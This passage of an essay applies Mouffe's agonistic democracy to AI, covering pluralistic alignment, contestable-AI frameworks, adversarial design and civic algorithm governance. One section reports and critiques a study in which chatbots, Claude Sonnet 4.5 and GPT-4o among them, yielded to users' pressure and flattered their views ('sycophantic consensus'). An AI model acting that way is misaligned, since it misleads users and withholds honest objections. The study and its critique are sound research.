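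Under steerable pluralism, a user or an institution chooses a viewpoint and the model answers from it. A libertarian campaigner could ask for the best case against compulsory voting and get it without a rebuttal. Steerable pluralism does not specify who may choose the viewpoint, so a government could, for example, fix the viewpoint of a model used in schools.

Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers match the spread of views in a population. Suppose 55% of a country supports compulsory voting, 35% opposes it and 10% is undecided. Across 100 answers, the model would argue for it in about 55, argue against it in about 35 and remain undecided in about 10. The developer has to choose which population to match, and Australians, who already have compulsory voting, might give a different spread from Americans. Ratto and colleagues warn that copying a distribution can reproduce the inequalities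 that shaped it. In Mouffe's terms, a model that copies today's spread of opinion could make a provisional hegemony look like a neutral fact about what people think.

### Agreeing with each user in turn

All three forms concern the views a model can express across many answers. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that covering many views overall is not enough, because a model can do so and still flatter each user. People often reveal their opinion when they ask a question, and companies train models on human ratings that tend to reward agreement.

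Suppose 60 users favor compulsory voting, 40 oppose it, and the model agrees with every one of them. In symbols, the overall share of answers expressing view y is

P(y) = Σ P(v) × P(y | v), summed over all user views v

Suppose 60 percent of users hold one view and 40 percent hold another, and a model agrees with each user it talks to. Its answers split 60 to 40, as its users do, so it passes a test of distributional pluralism even though no user has met an objection. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "sycophantic consensus".

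To test how easily models give way under pressure, they wrote 198 pairs of user messages. The first message made a claim and asked for advice or support, and the second pressed for agreement without offering new evidence. In one pair, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and then tells the model to stop presenting both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73.2% of the conversations. Independent coders judged that 18.4% of its changes of position rested on a new reason and that 49.1% were capitulation. GPT-4o, which the team tested on 100 of the pairs, moved toward the user's view in 81.4% of them. Of its changes, 11.2% rested on a new reason and 62.3% were capitulation.

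Newer models have since replaced both, and several features of the test make the figures hard to interpret. The researchers considered the user's claim broadly correct in a third of the pairs, so agreeing was not always a fault. The coders also had to count unclear cases as capitulation. A more serious problem is that the main score, the Pluralistic Repair Score, is inconsistent with the other results. It is the product of three ratings of the model's second answer, each between 0 and 1, and one of them is whether the answer admits that its perspective is partial. Only 11.6% of Claude's second answers did so, so the average score cannot exceed 0.116, but Vishwarupe and colleagues report 0.21. They also did not measure whether either model covered many views overall. The experiment is therefore evidence that these models yielded under pressure, but the claim that a model can be pluralistic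 overall and still flatter each user is supported only by the paper's argument.

The argument is sound and matters to an agonist, even though Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Berlin, Bernard Williams and Rawls and never mention Mouffe. Citizens who hear only agreement from a chatbot may come to see their opponents as unreasonable, which makes it harder to treat them as adversaries. This effect depends on how much the chatbot replaces contact with opponents. A user who wants help with a leaflet against compulsory voting doesn't need a rebuttal from the model, because the other side will supply one.

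Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a remedy that is less agonistic than the diagnosis. They want a model to change its position only for good reasons, which is closer to Habermas than to Mouffe, who compares changing political sides to a conversion. They also ask whose idea of "principled" their coding rules express, and concede that the rules may wrongly treat a model as capitulating when it defers to oral tradition or lived experience.

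### Who sets the range, and what a represented view can do

Mouffe draws a boundary herself, so she could not object to Overton pluralism simply for having one. Someone who would restrict the vote to property owners rejects political equality and is an enemy in her terms. An activist who boycotts elections is a harder case, because the boycott may come from a commitment to equality. By her standard, the people who set the range of responses should be accountable for it as a political decision, and calling those responses "reasonable" makes that less likely.

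Ratto and colleagues would make the decision more visible, although they draw on the sociologists George Herbert Mead and Pierre Bourdieu and on Habermas, not on Mouffe. They want models to represent social roles, including their duties and relations of authority, instead of anonymous opinions. On compulsory voting, such a model might answer as an election official, a civil liberties lawyer and a worker who would lose a shift to vote. It would record why it included each role and whether anyone contested the choice. Ratto and colleagues would still deny equal standing to harmful or oppressive perspectives, so someone has to identify those. Critics could use the record to challenge specific choices, but it would not give them a way to change those choices.

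Making a model's answers more diverse does not give the people whose views appear in them any more control over the model. A model could explain the case against compulsory voting fairly to millions of people while the developer alone decided how to train it, who could steer it and which population's views it should reproduce.

Wichers describes a Japanese example of a connection to power. Before the 2026 election to Japan's lower house, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot that answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but a significant minority of voters worried about the social programs it funds. Team Mirai represented them and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote. The party took one side and let voters judge it, so the chatbot did not have to reconcile the two. This is closer to Mouffe's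 model than either the Habermas Machine or a chatbot that lists several views.

Even so, the party did not fully control what the chatbot said. Its published code contained a list of blocked terms that limited what the chatbot would say on some issues, and Wichers could not establish whether the party knew about the specific restrictions. The chatbot also ran on Claude, which has limits set by Anthropic. Japanese voters could hold Team Mirai to account for its position on the tax but had no comparable way to challenge Anthropic's rules about what Claude would discuss.

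## Technologies designed to be contested

People who object to an AI system's rules seldom have a way to act on the objection. Some designers think technology itself should help people object, and they were already drawing on Mouffe a decade before ChatGPT. The design scholar Carl DiSalvo set out the approach in *Adversarial Design* (2012). In the Domus interview *How can design contribute to democracy?* (2018), he grants that designers help democracy by making its procedures simpler and more accessible, as a clearer ballot paper would. But he thinks seeing design's role only this way reduces democracy to a set of mechanisms, and he credits Mouffe with challenging that view.

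DiSalvo also changed Mouffe's theory. Kate Crawford notes in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (2016) that Mouffe's adversaries are people in a political struggle, while DiSalvo applies the word to designed objects and systems. An object can therefore count as adversarial even if no organized group ever uses it.

### Three tactics and a living lab

DiSalvo pairs each of his three tactics with a type of computing. He pairs the first, revealing hegemony, with information design. For example, visitors to They Rule, a website the artist Josh On launched in 2001, can map who sits on the boards of the largest US companies and see how often firms that look independent share directors.

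The tactic for social robots is to reconfigure the remainder, Bonnie Honig's term for what a political settlement leaves out. Most household machines run at the touch of a button, which leaves out other ways of relating to them. Kelly Dobson's Blendie, a converted 1950s blender, instead runs only when someone growls at it, and it matches its speed to the pitch of the voice.

The third tactic, articulating collectives, uses networked everyday objects to join people together. Natural Fuse, by Usman Haque's design studio, connected houseplants and electrical appliances in different homes. Together, members could use only as much power as their plants offset in carbon. If someone took more, the system could kill other people's plants.

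They Rule comes closest to Mouffe's politics, since it identifies who holds power. Blendie challenges an assumption about machines, but it is hard to say who the adversary would be. None of the three projects gives people a way to change the arrangement it exposes.

Participatory design, in which designers work with the people who will use a product, seems better placed to do that, but critics say it has often failed. According to Hackers & Designers' *Figuring Things Out Together*, theorists who draw on Mouffe and Jacques Rancière object that it invites some people and leaves others out, and that its reliance on consensus can confirm existing power relations while looking inclusive. In Malmö, Sweden, Erling Björgvinsson, Pelle Ehn and Per-Anders Hillgren tried to answer this kind of criticism with "living labs", which they meant to be agonistic public spaces instead of places for reaching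 consensus. The labs worked for several years with local groups, including an association of immigrant women. These groups already had their own members and aims, which makes this work closer to Mouffe's ideas than most adversarial objects are.

### Crawford and the hidden contest

Crawford applies Mouffe to algorithms that rank and recommend. She borrows the term "calculated publics" from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie to describe groups that an algorithm constructs and then presents to people as if they existed. In one of her scenes, a woman looks up the technology critic Evgeny Morozov on Amazon and learns that customers who bought his book also bought books by Eric Schmidt and Kevin Kelly, both of whom Morozov has publicly criticized. The list presents the three writers as a single taste and doesn't show that they disagree. Amazon does not disclose who these customers are, or whether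 they loved or hated what they bought.

A ranking can hide a dispute in the same way. If a site sorts posts by upvotes minus downvotes, a post with 900 upvotes and 600 downvotes scores 300 and appears above a post with 250 upvotes and no downvotes. Readers see no sign of the 600 objections. Crawford describes how Reddit users upvoted a theory that a missing student was one of the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013, and within an hour news organizations were naming him. The student had nothing to do with the bombing. Many users had disputed the theory in the same discussion, but its position at the top made it look like the community's conclusion.

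Crawford proposes keeping the argument visible. Wikipedia has a "talk" page and an edit history for each article, and she suggests that YouTube and Facebook could similarly show why people wanted a video or post removed. She prefers this to publishing the algorithm, which companies would resist and few people would read. A talk page would have helped in the Reddit case, where the objections were the most important information, but it would not change who decides what to remove.

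Crawford also counts trolls and hackers as players in an agonistic system, which stretches Mouffe's theory. In 2009, members of the forum 4chan rigged *Time* magazine's online poll of influential people so that the first letters of the top names spelled out a message. They beat *Time* but also made everyone else's votes worthless, and adversaries in Mouffe's sense don't treat each other that way.

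### An image generator that argues back

Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, built the most direct test of Mouffe's ideas in generative AI. They were responding to a controversy in early 2024, when Google's Gemini drew Nazi soldiers as people of color. In their view, Google had imposed its own standard of diversity without involving users. They also reject the usual alternative of giving users exactly the picture they intended, because that leaves users' assumptions unchallenged.

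Their agonistic interface searches Wikipedia for 50 pages related to the subject of a prompt, and a language model keeps the 40 most relevant. The system then gives each page a controversy score:

controversy = total number of edits ÷ number of different editors

A page with 3,000 edits by 500 people scores 6, while one with 3,000 edits by 1,500 people scores 2. The score is meant to detect disputes, in which people keep coming back to change each other's text. It is crude, because a page that a few enthusiasts have polished for years would also score highly.

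The system keeps the 20 highest-scoring pages. A language model guesses five ways an average person might picture the subject, then uses each page to write an interpretation that challenges them. For each interpretation, the user sees a description, a small picture and the source. Clicking on an interpretation brings up a justification in the form "You may assume X, but Y". After three seconds, the user can accept the interpretation, edit it and generate images.

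The researchers compared this with three other interfaces. The first, a plain generator, drew whatever the user typed. The second rewrote prompts to specify varied ancestry and gender, using a reportedly leaked instruction from OpenAI's image generator. The third suggested more detailed and attractive versions of the prompt. Twenty-nine students at one US university each chose a subject, such as Jesus, a gun owner or the French Revolution, and made a collage of ten images with the plain generator. They then used the other three interfaces, in varying order, to replace images they wanted to improve, and explained their choices aloud.

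With the agonistic interface, participants said an added image expanded their original intention 21% of the time, compared with 8% for prompt suggestions, 7% for automatic diversity and 3% for the plain generator. They gave diversity as a reason for 48% of their additions, compared with 28% under automatic diversity. These figures come from the paper's introduction, and its results tables give slightly lower ones in the same order (19%, 6%, 5% and 2% for expansion, and 45% and 24% for diversity). Both sets support the main finding that participants cared more about diversity when the system gave a reason for it than when it altered their prompts without being asked. Several participants called the automatic version inaccurate or inauthentic.

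The percentages are based on a small number of images. Participants added about three images each with the agonistic interface, or roughly 90 in total, and fewer than 20 of these expanded a participant's intention. Two thirds of the images matched what the participant already wanted. Participants rated how much the interface had made them rethink their mental picture at 2.97 out of 5, where 3 means "somewhat". The next highest score was 2.03, for the plain generator. The two lead authors conducted the interviews and classified the answers.

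The experiment cannot show whether its effects came from conflict or from new information. One participant asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and got a suggestion based on Haiti's declaration. The participant had assumed the American one and felt "so narrow-minded", but the exchange involved no disagreement. The study did not include an interface that offered surprising facts from uncontroversial pages, which might have done as well.

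Shaw and colleagues read Mouffe as making reflection a core principle of agonistic contestation, but she puts much more weight on passion and collective identity. Reflecting on other views is at least as important to deliberative democrats as to agonists. The study measured what individuals thought while making a collage in a lab. It did not bring together groups that disagree about how to depict a migrant or a gun owner, so it can't show whether such an interface would help them treat each other as adversaries. Like the pluralistic models that offer a range of answers, the interface shows the user several views and leaves the user to choose.

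### Contestable AI by design

Research on contestable AI is mostly about decisions such as fining someone or ending their benefits, which the person affected can't replace by generating another, as they could with an image they dislike. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviewed this research and drew from it five features that a system should have and six practices for developing one.

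Suppose a city sends out camera cars that read number plates and issue parking fines, and a nurse gets a fine while visiting a patient. The five features would work as follows:

- **Built-in safeguards.** A second automated system, outside the parking department, checks the fine and refers any disagreement to a person.
- **Interactive control.** A parking officer can correct or override the decision.
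- **Explanations.** The nurse learns how the system reached the decision and also why the city thinks it is justified.
- **Human review.** The nurse can put her case to someone with the authority to cancel the fine.
- **Tools for scrutiny.** Outside groups get the documents they need to examine the whole system.

The practices apply from planning onward. The city assesses likely harms before building anything, tests the system with feedback from the people it affects, monitors it after launch, trains those who use it and gives outside bodies a role in oversight. The remaining practice is an agonistic approach to machine learning, which lets affected people argue for other ways of turning events into data. A car that stops outside a clinic for four minutes could be recorded as a violation in one dataset and as a patient being dropped off in another. Alfrink and colleagues want this argument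 to continue for as long as the system exists, with every settlement open to revision, and they warn that a single consultation can become "participation theater".

They present the framework as preliminary, and *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had validated it. The same paper summarizes its aim as "leveraging conflict for continuous system improvement". Contestable AI and Mouffe diverge on this aim. The nurse's complaint can improve the system, but residents who want no cameras on their streets object to having the system at all. A city that treats their objection as feedback has already decided to use the cameras.

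*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) identifies Mouffe's theory as the philosophy behind much of contestable AI research and turns it into a metaphor for designers, the Agonistic Arena. The metaphor presents a public AI system as a space where people treat conflict as productive, and where problems arise because they have too few chances to confront each other. The article argues that people should be able to dispute both individual decisions and the system's design, and that agonistic development would let them decide whether to use AI at all.

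To evaluate the metaphor, the researchers put it into an infographic and held five workshops in which 18 practitioners used it to redesign existing public AI systems, producing ten concept designs. In analyzing them, the researchers also identified two competing metaphors for public AI, the Black Box and the Sovereign. The evaluation concerned how designers think. No city built the designs, and nobody subject to a real system tried to use them to contest it.

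### One decision or the whole system

Even if the nurse wins her appeal, her colleagues may still be fined at the same address. The 2022 framework acknowledges that appeals deal with cases one at a time and put the burden on individuals, and it suggests publishing appeals so that people can find others in the same position. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, similarly argue that the public needs ways to contest decisions collectively.

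Even collective scrutiny can leave a system's purpose unquestioned. In the framework, scrutiny of the whole system means tracing whether it meets its stated objectives. A campaign group could prove that the camera cars miss their accuracy targets, but residents who reject the objective of photographing every street need a body with the power to drop that objective.

Since 2016, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored families for the risk of maltreatment when someone calls the county's child welfare hotline. Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that staff using their own judgment cut this to 9%. Human control over individual decisions substantially reduced the disparity, but it did not address the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to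 children.

### Organized publics and recorded objections

Technology can help people organize such a challenge. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, kept its workers from sharing information about jobs. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes how Turkopticon, a separate tool, exposed clients who treated workers badly and helped workers act together for better jobs. In DiSalvo's terms, Turkopticon articulated a collective. Unlike Natural Fuse, it connected people who already shared a grievance.

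The philosopher John Dewey thought a public forms when people recognize a problem that affects them all and act on it together. Amazon's calculated public of book buyers does neither. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows a public of Dewey's kind, which formed around the algorithm that allocates donor kidneys in the United States. The weight the algorithm gives to age or medical history can determine who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to let patients and donor families take part. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The case is good evidence that groups with opposed interests can reshape an algorithm. It fits strict agonism less well, because the conflict ended in a rough consensus, though Mouffe would call that consensus a respite.

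A group also has to survive its own disagreements, and adding a feature for submitting complaints does not create a group that can. ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota, came under strain in 2022 when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which outraged some of its members and pleased others. Doran Schrantz, its director at the time, said the coalition held together because its leaders had practiced negotiating their differences in regular meetings for years. The following year, ISAIAH helped pass a major package of social legislation.

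Organized groups can still find that an agency records what they say and carries on. Pandey and Saxena (2026) call this the legibility trap in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They build not on Mouffe but on the political scientist James Scott, who studied how states simplify society to administer it. To prove that they consulted people, agencies produce meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports. They choose the categories for these records in advance, and a demand not to deploy a system fits none of them.

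Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three US cases. Allegheny County reported six project-specific meetings with "the community", but the outside participants it named were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families whose data went into the tool do not appear as participants in any of the documents. The county's ethical review discussed how accurately the tool predicted risk, but not whether poverty should count as a risk.

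Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 with no public input or council approval. Residents testified against renewing it in 2020, and the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that it had turned her testimony into one more preference to outweigh. This part of their case is weaker, because their source for the meeting is a news report that may have left out some of the council's reasons, and because losing a vote in an elected council is not the same as being ignored. Mouffe expects one side to lose. The opponents kept campaigning and in 2021 won an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. The ordinance's exception for "exigent circumstances",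 which it leaves the police to define, is better evidence for the trap.

The city council in Oakland, California, may approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's better result to four conditions: a binding power to refuse, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city and a yearly review. Residents won these by organizing. Early Scandinavian participatory design had similar backing. In the UTOPIA project, which Ehn worked on long before his work in Malmö, trade unions gave workers a legal agreement that management could not set aside. Collective Constitutional AI met none of the four conditions, since Anthropic was not obliged to adopt the public's choices.

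Three cases from one country cannot establish a general law, and Pandey and Saxena say that a single well-designed process that held an agency accountable without outside legal authority would refute their argument. They also found limits in Oakland, where a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents that the privacy commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue the documents.
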